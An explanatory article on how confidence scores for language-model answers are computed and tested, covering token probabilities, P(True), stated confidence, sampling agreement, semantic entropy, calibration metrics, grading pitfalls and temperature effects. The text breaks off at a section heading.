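# How reliable are confidence scores from language models, and can they be manipulated?

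## What a confidence score is and where the number comes from

A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1 or 0% and 100%, that estimates how likely a language model's answer is to be correct. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their wrong answers often read as smoothly as their right ones, so tone is a poor guide to which are correct. A score gives people another way to sort them. For example, a clinic might send every answer that scores below 80% to a doctor, while a search tool might hide those answers.

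A confidence score has to track correctness to be useful, but no part of a language model directly measures whether an answer is true. Every kind of score is an indirect estimate, calculated from the probabilities of the model's words, the text it writes, or the activity inside the network.

### Tokens, logits and the token score

A model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. With three candidate tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

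The software then picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Before a random draw, it can divide the logits by a number called the sampling temperature. A higher temperature makes the choices more varied. The software adds the new token to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text.

A token score is any score computed from these probabilities. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product, 0.36, is the probability of that exact string. But the product shrinks as answers get longer. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each also multiply to about 0.36, even though each one had a high probability. Many researchers therefore use the geometric mean, which for three tokens is the cube root of the product. The short answer then scores 0.71 and the long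 one 0.95. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that this kind of correction has had some practical success but has little theory behind it.

Software usually reports the natural logarithm of each probability, called the "logprob". Google's developer guide *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* explains that a logprob of 0 means certainty and that all other values are negative, with values nearer 0 meaning a more probable token. Adding logprobs is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the average logprob of the three-token answer (about −0.34) converts back to the same 0.71.

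Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) checked whether such probabilities matched the rate of correct answers in the models T5, BART and GPT-2. Their answer, in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, was "a relatively emphatic no".

### What a token score measures

One reason for the mismatch is that a token score measures how likely a wording is. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives probability 0.5 to "Paris", 0.3 to "It's Paris" and 0.15 to "The capital of France is Paris". It has put 0.95 on one answer, yet no single version scores above 0.5. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) makes this point about GPT-3 and adds that summing over all paraphrases is sometimes feasible for a simple claim but not for a complex one. A token score can also be too high, because a popular misconception may have a very probable wording.

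The score also depends on the text before the answer, so a token score should be reported with its prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only the prompt before it. They tested 20 combinations of five open models and four sets of questions. After a bare question, the average token score (a geometric mean) was 0.149. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability, the same answers averaged 0.732. The scores after the bare question were below the models' actual accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations, and those after the original prompt were above it in all 20. The instruction accounted for most of the change in how token scores compared with the models' stated percentages, probably because asking for a short guess makes short wordings more likely, whether or not the guess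 is right.

### P(True)

Multiple-choice questions avoid the paraphrase problem because each answer is a single letter. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, found that the company's largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities when a question came with lettered options. Answers that a model gave a probability of about 70% were right about 70% of the time. These probabilities only compare the listed options. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell.

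The same researchers then turned open questions into multiple-choice ones. They had the model answer a question, then put the question and the proposed answer into a new prompt with two options, (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A). If the model gives 0.85 to the token for "True" and 0.15 to the one for "False", P(True) is 0.85. Small details of the set-up matter. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of several spellings, such as "True" with a leading space and "TRUE", since each can be a separate token. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model its full response, including the reasoning, while other papers show only the short final answer.

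P(True) is still a token score, but it scores the model's verdict on whether an answer is correct. That makes it a better candidate for measuring correctness if the verdicts are reliable. In Kadavath and colleagues' tests, the verdicts were poor when the prompt contained no worked examples, with P(True) near 50% for typical answers. Adding examples improved the calibration. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, mainly on questions with short answers. Models were worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models, perhaps because a model's own mistakes are answers it rates as plausible.

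### Stated confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model to write one, such as "90%". This is called stated confidence, and papers also call it verbalized or verbal confidence. Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced it in 2022 by training GPT-3 to follow each arithmetic answer with a percentage or a word such as "medium". In the training examples, they set the correct percentage to GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem. They acknowledged that this was crude. For example, 10 × 10 = 100 could be labeled with a low percentage because GPT-3 failed most two-digit multiplications.

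A year later, in *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) skipped the special training and simply asked for a confidence score in the prompt. For the ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude models of 2023, the stated scores were typically better calibrated than probabilities estimated from repeated samples. That result made stated confidence popular, but the models tested are now several generations old.

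The model generates the "90" in "90%" the same way it generates any other text, from logits and a softmax. Nothing in that process forces the number to agree with the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so a model can write "90%" after an answer whose token score is 0.36. Lin, Hilton and Evans suspected that their GPT-3 could write only percentages that appeared in its training examples.

The confidence a model states is not necessarily arbitrary. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work that traced stated confidence to activity inside the model while it was still answering. That activity explained differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue more cautiously in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that stated numbers may match accuracy over many answers without reliably reflecting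 the model's internal state on any particular one.

### Agreement and semantic entropy

Another approach is to ask a model the same question several times and measure how much its answers vary. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D, under identical instructions. Suppose that out of ten answers, seven name G12C, two name G12D and one names something else. The agreement score, which papers call self-consistency, is the share of the most common answer, here 70%.

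Answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", have to be grouped before they are counted. Farquhar and colleagues grouped two answers together if each implied the other in the context of the question, and they used a second language model to judge this. They then computed semantic entropy, which measures the spread over the groups, by multiplying each group's share by its natural logarithm, adding up the results and reversing the sign. Shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.80 nats, the unit of entropy when natural logarithms are used. Ten samples with one meaning give 0, and ten with ten different meanings give 2.30. Higher entropy means more doubt, so it runs in the opposite direction to a confidence score. Entropy can also differ when agreement is the same. Splits of 7, 2 and 1 and of 7, 1, 1 and 1 both have 70% agreement, but the second has an entropy of 0.94 rather than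 0.80.

The full version of the method weights each group by the token probabilities of its answers. A simpler version uses only the counts, as above, and performed about as well. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had a 79% chance of rating a random correct answer as more likely to be correct than a random wrong one. The chance was 70% for P(True) and 69% for entropy without grouping by meaning. The grouping can also be wrong. When some samples dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998, the method counted two meanings and flagged a correct answer.

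These scores measure consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. If it learned a misconception from its training data and repeats it in all ten samples, agreement is 100% and entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and designed their method to detect only arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next.

Some tasks may also need fewer than ten samples. *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) measured only how concentrated the probabilities were for the first meaningful token of a single answer. If a model's probability is split between Canberra and Sydney as the capital of Australia, the split already shows at that token. On short factual questions, with three small open models, this score separated right from wrong answers about as well as checking whether ten sampled answers agreed in meaning, and it took roughly an eleventh of the computation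 to generate answers. Like the agreement check, it fails to detect false answers that the model gives with high confidence.

### What each score needs

Some confidence scores require more than the model's text. One example is an internal probe, a small classifier that uses the activity inside the network to predict whether an answer is right. Building one requires the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the network) and a set of questions with known answers to train it on.

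| Score | Access needed | Amount of generation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token score | Token probabilities | One answer | How likely this wording is after this prompt |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One answer and a one-token verdict | How likely "True" is as a verdict on the answer |
| Stated confidence | Text only | One answer and a few extra tokens | Which number the model writes on request |
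| Agreement score | Text only | Several answers, often ten | How often the same answer comes back |
| Semantic entropy | Text, and a way to compare meanings | Several answers, often ten | How widely the meanings spread |
| Internal probe | Model weights | About one answer | Whether internal activity resembles that behind correct answers |

The scores in the first two rows are no longer available for many commercial models. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove the temperature setting and any request for token probabilities when reasoning mode is on. Reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so their users cannot obtain a token score or read P(True) directly. The smaller GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning. Google's position is less clear. A user's post on its developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini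 models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, reports that these two models returned no logprobs, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

Tian and colleagues worked around the same restriction in 2023 by asking the model the true-or-false question repeatedly and counting the replies. This gives a rough estimate of P(True) but requires many more calls. Apart from this workaround, users of a closed model can use only stated confidence and agreement. Every method in the table can be used with models whose weights are downloadable.

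### Calibration and discrimination

A good confidence score has two properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the answers scored 80% are right. Scores are overconfident when their average is higher than the average accuracy. Discrimination is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, even if all the scores are too high or too low.

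Confidence scores can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. If a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and attaches "60%" to every answer, its scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help find the 400 errors. If it instead attaches 99% to every right answer and 97% to every wrong one, the scores are badly calibrated, since every answer scored 97% is wrong, but a cut-off at 98% catches all the errors.

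Which property matters depends on the use. An editor with time to check 100 answers out of 1,000 needs only a good ranking. Someone weighing a 10% risk of error against the cost of a second opinion needs the 10% to be accurate. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. A correction fitted on questions with known answers can adjust the scores, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same score.

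Both properties of a score can change with the set of questions. Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 on addition and subtraction, where its median accuracy was 21%. When they then tested it on problems with several correct answers, where its median accuracy was 65%, its stated confidence was too low.

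## Testing a score against questions with known answers

Testing whether a score is calibrated, or whether it ranks answers well, requires questions with known answers. Developers rarely publish the results of such tests. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports for nine models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. A published result would apply to the developer's questions and prompts, so people who rely on a score should test it on questions and prompts of their own.

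The test has six steps:

1. Collect questions like those the system will face in use, with known answers.
2. Fix the settings: the model version, the prompt, the sampling temperature and the method of computing the score.
3. Run the model on every question, record each answer with its score, and grade the answer right or wrong.
4. Group the answers by score.
5. Compute the metrics.
6. Add confidence intervals. These are statistical ranges that show how far a result could move by chance, and they have nothing to do with the model's own confidence.

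The questions in step 1 should be hard enough to produce errors. A model that is right 95% of the time makes about five mistakes on 100 questions, which is too few to show whether its mistakes get lower scores than its correct answers.

### Expected calibration error

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Its scores take only three values:

| Score | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
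|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

A reliability diagram plots these groups with the score on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. Perfectly calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. Here all three points lie below it, so the scores are overconfident.

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the size of each group:

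ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average score|

The last column of the table adds up to 0.16, so the scores are off by 16 percentage points on average. ECE ignores the direction of the error, but the average score (86%) is above the overall accuracy (70%), so the scores are too high on average.

### Brier score and AUROC

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between each score p and its outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

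Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × sum of (p − y)²

An answer scored 95% adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 to the sum if it is right and 0.95² = 0.9025, or 361 times as much, if it is wrong. In the example, the 95% group adds 10.95, the 80% group 8.40 and the 50% group 2.50. Dividing the sum, 21.85, by the 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.2185.

AUROC measures discrimination. It pairs every right answer with every wrong one and counts how often the right one has the higher score, with ties counting half:

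AUROC = (pairs where the right answer scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

With 70 right and 30 wrong answers, there are 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 972 pairs, and 816 are ties, which count as half, so AUROC is (972 + 408) ÷ 2,100 = 0.657. Ties are common because the model used only three scores. Subtracting 20 points from every score would not change AUROC, because the answers would stay in the same order.

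### How a useless score can look good

Now replace every score in the example with 70%, the model's overall accuracy. The new score says nothing about which answers are wrong, but it beats the original on two of the three metrics. The last row of this table shows the original scores after a correction that moves each group to its actual accuracy:

| Scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
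| Original: 95%, 80%, 50% | 0.16 | 0.2185 | 0.657 |
| Constant: 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Corrected: 80%, 60%, 40% | 0 | 0.192 | 0.657 |

The constant score gets a perfect ECE because it makes only one claim, that 70% of the answers are right, and the claim is true. Its Brier score is better than the original's for a similar reason. When all answers in a group share a score, the Brier score splits into three parts:

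Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Calibration error is the average squared gap between score and accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 here. Resolution measures how widely the groups' accuracy varies around the overall accuracy. The original scores total 0.0265 + 0.21 − 0.018 = 0.2185. The constant score has no calibration error or resolution, so its total is 0.21. The original total is higher because its calibration error is larger than its resolution. Correcting the original scores removes the calibration error and keeps the resolution.

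This happens with real models too. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared recalibrated scores from small Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions, 28% of which the models answered correctly. Stated confidence looked better by ECE (0.033 against 0.068 for agreement), but it stayed close to the models' low overall accuracy and never went above 50% in nine of ten combinations of model and question set. Agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, warn about the same failure and show a reliability diagram next to every ECE so readers can see whether the scores cluster in a narrow range.

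The Brier score also has a weakness when used to compare models, because it rewards accuracy as well as good confidence scores. According to *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, a model that gives every answer the same confidence q and has accuracy a gets a Brier score of q² + a(1 − 2q). At 90% confidence, the model gets 0.33 if it is right 60% of the time and a better score of 0.17 if it is right 80% of the time, even though its confidence scores are equally uninformative. A useful report gives accuracy, a reliability diagram, and all three metrics.

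### How much of the result is chance

In the example, the model gave 10 answers a score of 50%, and 4 of them were right. By the Wilson method, which suits small samples, the 95% confidence interval for that group's accuracy runs from about 17% to 69%, so the group is too small to show whether 50% was too high. The top group had 48 right out of 60, which gives an interval of about 68% to 88% and rules out an accuracy of 95%.

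For ECE, the Brier score and AUROC, researchers usually compute intervals with the bootstrap. They draw 100 answers at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recompute the metric. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. To compare two confidence scores, they compute the metric for both on the same draw each time and find the interval for the difference. The textbook method, which assumes a normal distribution, is unreliable for small tests, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it with fewer than a few hundred questions.

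Both methods give intervals that are too narrow if they treat related questions as independent. Ten questions about one passage carry less information than ten about different passages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for such clusters could more than triple the standard error, the usual measure of chance variation. An interval also reflects only the chance variation from which questions were in the test. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes that its own bootstrap intervals do not cover how results would change with different models, datasets or prompts.

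ECE is also too high on average, because it takes the absolute value of each gap, so random errors in opposite directions add up instead of canceling. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that the usual estimate is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. If the three groups in the example had true accuracies of exactly 95%, 80% and 50%, a test with 100 answers would still give an ECE of about 0.04 on average. With 1,000 answers it would be about 0.014. An ECE of 0.03 from a small test is therefore no evidence of miscalibration, and the ECEs of two models tested on different numbers of questions are hard to compare. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) offers an estimator that removes much of this bias, and *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) estimates the bias from the standard errors and subtracts it.

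### Why the settings have to be fixed

Kim and Kang's study shows how much step 2 matters by changing only the text before each answer. They tested five instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on four question sets covering trivia, science, common misconceptions and academic subjects. Each of the 20 combinations of model and question set had 734 to 1,155 answers. The stated confidence came from the same reply as the answer, and both the confidence and the grade stayed fixed while the text changed.

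The researchers compared the calibration of stated confidence and the token score. When they took the token score after a bare question, the two differed in expected calibration error by 0.304 on average. Taking it after the original prompt changed the difference by 0.287, so the choice of text mattered almost as much as the choice of score. In 8 of the 20 combinations, changing the text changed which score was better calibrated, and the confidence intervals supported both results in all 8.

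The token score's mean ECE was almost the same after the bare question (0.309) and the original prompt (0.308), but the scores were mostly too low after the bare question and too high after the original prompt. Which text gave better calibration depended on how often the model was right. The original prompt was better in 8 of the 10 combinations where accuracy was above 50%, and in none where it was below 50%.

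The prompt also changed how well the token score ranked the answers. Its AUROC rose from 0.568 after the bare question to 0.757 after the original prompt, and it rose in all 20 combinations. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout, so it appears better than the token score at finding errors if researchers use the bare question, but worse if they use the original prompt. The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. The study covers only short English answers from open models that did not reason first, so the size of the effect in today's leading models is unknown.

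Kim and Kang also tested what stated confidence responds to. They inserted an answer of their own choosing where the model's guess would go and had the model write only the probability. The results are not encouraging for anyone who wants to use a model to check answers from elsewhere:

- Wording changed the number. The trivia set lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the main form got 11.4 points more than the first alternative, although both are correct.
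- The correct answer got only 5.6 points more than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. It got the same number in 46% of pairs and a lower one in 22%.
- On questions the model had answered wrongly, its own wrong answer got 4.4 points more than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct one.

The models did notice blatant errors. The correct answer to an unrelated question got 18% on average.

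The researchers turned their results into a checklist for reports that compare stated confidence with token scores. Most of the items correspond to a choice they varied:

| What to report | Effect of varying it |
|---|---|
| The full text before the answer when the token score was computed | Moved the ECE difference by 0.287 |
| Whether the token score belongs to the model's own answer or to the reference answer | Moved it by 0.054 to 0.224 |
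| The grading rule and answer format | Exact matching moved it by 0.005 to 0.181 |
| How token probabilities were combined | Moved it by 0.054 to 0.060 |
| The method of estimating ECE, with its groups | Moved it by 0.004 to 0.027 |
| The source and exact wording of any supplied answer | Moved stated confidence by 11.4 points |

The checklist also includes the prompt and decoding settings that produced the answers, a ranking metric such as AUROC alongside ECE, and uncertainty intervals for the difference between two scores. Kim and Kang recommend testing a score with the prompt people will actually use, because no prompt text is neutral.

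### Groups and bins

The worked example has one group per score. Real scores can take many values, so researchers usually divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, often ten of equal width. Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose 50 answers scored 90% are right 70% of the time, and 50 answers scored 70% are right 90% of the time. If the two groups are in separate bins, ECE is 0.20. If a single bin covers 50% to 100%, the average score and the accuracy are both 80%, so ECE is 0. Narrow bins each hold few answers, so chance inflates ECE.

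Bins are least stable when a model uses few distinct scores, as models that state a percentage tend to do. A small change in the boundaries can then move hundreds of answers into another bin. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, computed ECE in several ways for the same answers and scores from GPT-5.2. Ten bins of equal width gave 0.082, and twenty gave 0.102. Ten bins with equal numbers of answers gave 0.051. A reader who saw 0.082 in one paper and 0.051 in another might think the second paper's model was much better calibrated.

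The number of bins can matter little when scores are more spread out. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), ECE for one model stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% for every number of bins from 10 to 25. Kim and Kang counted 8 combinations in which the better score flipped, whether they used 5 bins or 50. It is sensible to compute ECE with several sets of bins and distrust any conclusion that depends on one of them. The Brier score and AUROC avoid the problem because they use no bins.

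### How grading changes the result

Every metric depends on the answers being graded correctly. A program can reliably check answers to multiple-choice questions and most arithmetic, but free text is harder to grade. Requiring an exact match marks "Paris, France" wrong if the reference answer is "Paris", while accepting any answer that contains the reference marks "not Paris" right. Other methods measure how many words the answer shares with the reference, or use a second language model as the judge.

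A stricter grading rule lowers accuracy, which can favor one confidence score over another. When Kim and Kang switched to exact matching on three of their question sets, accuracy fell from 49% to 39%. When the prompt contained only the question, token scores were mostly below accuracy and stated confidence was above it, so the fall brought accuracy closer to the token scores and further from stated confidence. The difference in ECE between the two scores shifted by 0.181 in favor of the token scores. With the original prompt, both scores were already above accuracy, so both got worse and the difference shifted by only 0.005.

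Grading errors also affect AUROC. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) worked out that if a grader flips a random share e of the grades, and there are equal numbers of right and wrong answers, an AUROC of A becomes A × (1 − 2e) + e. If 10% of the grades are wrong, 0.80 drops to 0.74. Random errors like these pull every AUROC toward 0.5 but, apart from chance, don't change their order.

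Systematic grading errors are worse because they can change which confidence score looks best. Answer length is one cause, according to *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025). For example, a grader based on shared words may reject a correct answer because it is long, and a score that multiplies token probabilities will also be low because of the length. The score then appears to have detected an error, even though the answer was correct.

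Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, tested how automatic grading changes the ranking of confidence scores. They had people grade four small models' answers to 300 questions, then ranked seven kinds of score by AUROC, first with the human grades and then with automatic ones. The score that ranked first with human grades often came fourth to sixth with automatic graders that agreed poorly with people, but usually stayed near the top with those that agreed well. They also surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in language models and found that 91% used automatic grading. Only 23% of those had checked the grader against people.

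The choice of grader leaves room for abuse. Ielanskyi and colleagues showed that by picking the most favorable grader for each question set, they could raise the share of sets on which one simple token score ranked in the top three from 12.5% to 50%. They recommend computing the metric separately with several language-model judges and averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halved the variation in their estimates. Checking a sample of grades by hand also helps. Ghosh and colleagues reviewed 200 automatic grades and found five mistakes. In all five, the grader had rejected a correct math answer because of its formatting.

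### One answer or the model's chance of success

So far, the test has compared each score with the grade of one answer. But a model that samples its answers may get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. A score can therefore estimate either whether this answer is right or how often the model answers this question correctly. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "response calibration" for how well scores match the correctness of single answers, and "capability calibration" for how well they match the model's rate of correct answers to each question.

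Suppose a model gets a question right on 70% of attempts and its score is always 70%. The score has a squared error of 0 as an estimate of the model's chance of success, but an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 as an estimate of whether a single answer is right. A score that gives 100% to every right answer and 0% to every wrong one has no error on single answers, but it is always 30 or 70 percentage points away from the model's 70% chance of success.

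Yang and colleagues proved that, for a score that stays the same across attempts, the two Brier scores always differ by the variance of correctness:

capability Brier score = average response Brier score − average of m × (1 − m)

Here m is the model's expected accuracy on a question, the share of attempts it would get right in the long run. In the example, m × (1 − m) = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which accounts for the whole difference.

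Testing capability calibration takes more work, because one grade per question is not enough to estimate m. Yang and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question and estimated m as the share that were correct. Even then, the margin of error for a single question is about 10 percentage points when m is near 0.5, although the errors partly average out over many questions.

The right test depends on the decision. Deciding whether to show or act on a particular answer requires response calibration, while deciding which model should get a question, or how many attempts to make, requires capability calibration. If m, the model's chance of success on each attempt, is 0.7, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. A perfect response score can't support this calculation because it is always 0 or 1, which would imply that further attempts always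 fail or always succeed. Yang and colleagues used such a score to predict whether Qwen3-8B would solve each of 500 math problems within 64 attempts. The mean squared error was 0.154, compared with 0.013 for an internal probe trained to predict expected accuracy, even though the probe's estimates were imperfect and it used only the question.

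## What temperature and decoding settings do to each kind of score

Sampling temperature and related settings change how often a model gives each possible answer, but not what it has learned. These settings change some confidence scores a lot and others very little, so the same score can mean different things in two systems that run the same model.

Take three candidate tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, and suppose that each token is a complete answer. At a temperature of 0.5, the software divides the logits by 0.5 to get 4, 2 and 0. At a temperature of 2, it gets 1, 0.5 and 0. Softmax then gives these probabilities:

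| Setting | First option | Second option | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |

Temperature changes how far apart the options' probabilities are, but not their order. If one option is 2.7 times as probable as another at a temperature of 1, it is 7.4 times as probable at 0.5 and 1.6 times as probable at 2. As the temperature approaches 0, the top option's probability approaches 1. Software can't divide by 0, so it usually uses greedy decoding when the temperature is set to 0.

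The last row of the table adds a setting called top-p. It keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, drops the others and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Here the first two options add up to 0.910, so the third drops out and the first rises to 0.665 ÷ 0.910 = 0.731. A similar setting, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens. If the software applies temperature first, temperature also affects which tokens top-p keeps. A top-p of 0.9 removes the third option at a temperature of 1 but keeps it at 2, where the first two options add up to only 0.814.

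The model's logits are 2, 1 and 0 in every row, so the first option is just as likely to be true when its score is 0.867 as when it is 0.506.

### Token scores before and after temperature

Software can report a token's probability from before or after it applies these settings. If the model samples the first option, the probability before temperature is always 0.665, but the probability afterwards could be any of the four values in the first column, depending on the settings. With greedy decoding, the adjusted probability of each chosen token would be 1, so every answer would get a perfect token score. If the score is the product of the token probabilities, the gap widens with longer answers. For three such tokens, the product is 0.29 before temperature, 0.65 after a temperature of 0.5, and 0.13 after a temperature of 2.

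vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models, reports the probabilities from before temperature by default. According to its official guide, developers can change this with a setting called `--logprobs-mode`. The "processed" option gives the values after temperature, top-p and top-k. The guide lists the current default among the differences from the program's previous major version, so token scores saved before an upgrade may not be comparable with newer ones, even for the same model and the same answers.

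Probabilities from before temperature is applied are usually the better choice because a given answer to a given prompt then keeps the same score at every temperature. Temperature can also change which of two answers scores higher. Suppose one answer has a probability of 0.60 and a single alternative at 0.40, while an answer to a different prompt has a probability of 0.55 and nine alternatives at 0.05 each. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which raises the first answer to 0.69 and the second to 0.93. Because temperature can change the ranking in this way, it can affect AUROC as well as calibration.

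Anyone with the unadjusted probabilities of all the tokens can calculate the adjusted ones. The unadjusted probabilities can also be recovered after temperature is applied, but not after top-p, which discards the probabilities of the tokens it drops. Temperature scaling, a correction with a similar name, also divides logits by a number, but that number is fitted on questions with known answers and doesn't change which answer the model chooses.

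The average token score depends on temperature even when the reported probabilities are from before temperature is applied, because a higher temperature produces more of the less probable answers, which have lower scores. In the three-option example, the average unadjusted probability of the sampled answer falls from 0.61 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.51 at 1 and 0.43 at 2. A fair comparison of token scores across temperatures therefore needs either the same set of answers or a separate accuracy figure for each temperature.

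If a provider doesn't document whether its logprobs are adjusted for temperature, you can test this by sending the same prompt at two temperatures and comparing the logprob of the same first token. In the example, an unadjusted logprob would be −0.41 both times, while an adjusted one would be −0.14 at a temperature of 0.5 and −0.68 at 2.

P(True) needs the same check, since it is also a token probability. If "True" has a probability of 0.85 and "False" has 0.15 before temperature is applied, P(True) becomes 0.97 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.70 at a temperature of 2. With only two options, these changes can't reorder the answers, so they affect calibration but not AUROC. Temperature also affects estimates of P(True) made by counting repeated replies, because the share of "True" replies approaches the adjusted probability. At a temperature of 2, about 70% of the replies would be "True", and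 under greedy decoding all of them would be.

### Agreement and semantic entropy

Agreement scores depend directly on temperature because they come from counting sampled answers. Over many samples, the share of the most common answer approaches its adjusted probability. The table shows what happens to each score in the three-option example, with the semantic entropy worked out for three answers that differ in meaning:

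| Score | Greedy decoding | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token score of the first option, before temperature | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Token score of the first option, after temperature | 1 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Agreement score | 100% | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| Semantic entropy (nats) | 0 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 1.02 |

Greedy decoding makes agreement useless as a confidence score. If decoding is fully deterministic, all ten samples are the same, so every question gets 100% agreement and an entropy of 0. A model that is right 67% of the time would then have an ECE of 0.33 and an AUROC of 0.5. Very high temperatures cause the opposite problem, because samples start to vary even when the model assigns one answer a high probability.

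*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) studied language models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS families as judges that compare two answers and pick the better one. For the agreement scores, the researchers tried temperatures from 0 to 1.5 and between 5 and 30 samples per comparison. Calibration was worst at a temperature of 0, as the arithmetic predicts. For most models it was best at 0.7, with ten samples.

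The best temperature is the one at which agreement matches accuracy. It depends on the model and the questions, so 0.7 isn't right for every case. On JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs of correct and incorrect answers, agreement was generally too high for the Llama judges and too low for the Qwen judges. Raising the temperature tends to lower agreement, which would help the Llama judges but hurt the Qwen judges.

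Smaller changes in temperature can make little difference. Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested ten open models on 1,810 medical questions from 11 specialties. They sampled ten answers to each question and computed the entropy of the options chosen. They used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, then repeated the test at a temperature of 1.0. The change had little effect on the models' accuracy ranking, on the calibration of entropy, or on how well entropy separated right answers from wrong ones.

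DeepSeek-R1-70B, a model that reasons before it answers, was an exception because its accuracy and calibration both got worse at a temperature of 1.0. Its ECE at that temperature was 0.119, the highest of the ten models, but its AUROC of 0.898 was also the highest. Testoni and Calixto did not establish why the model got worse and suggested that the best settings may vary by model or even by task.

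At any temperature above 0, agreement scores are noisy because they come from a limited number of samples. An answer that the model gives 67% of the time in the long run will appear between five and eight times in ten samples with a probability of about 82%. The same model, question and settings could therefore produce agreement scores of 50% and 80%.

### Stated confidence over ten temperatures

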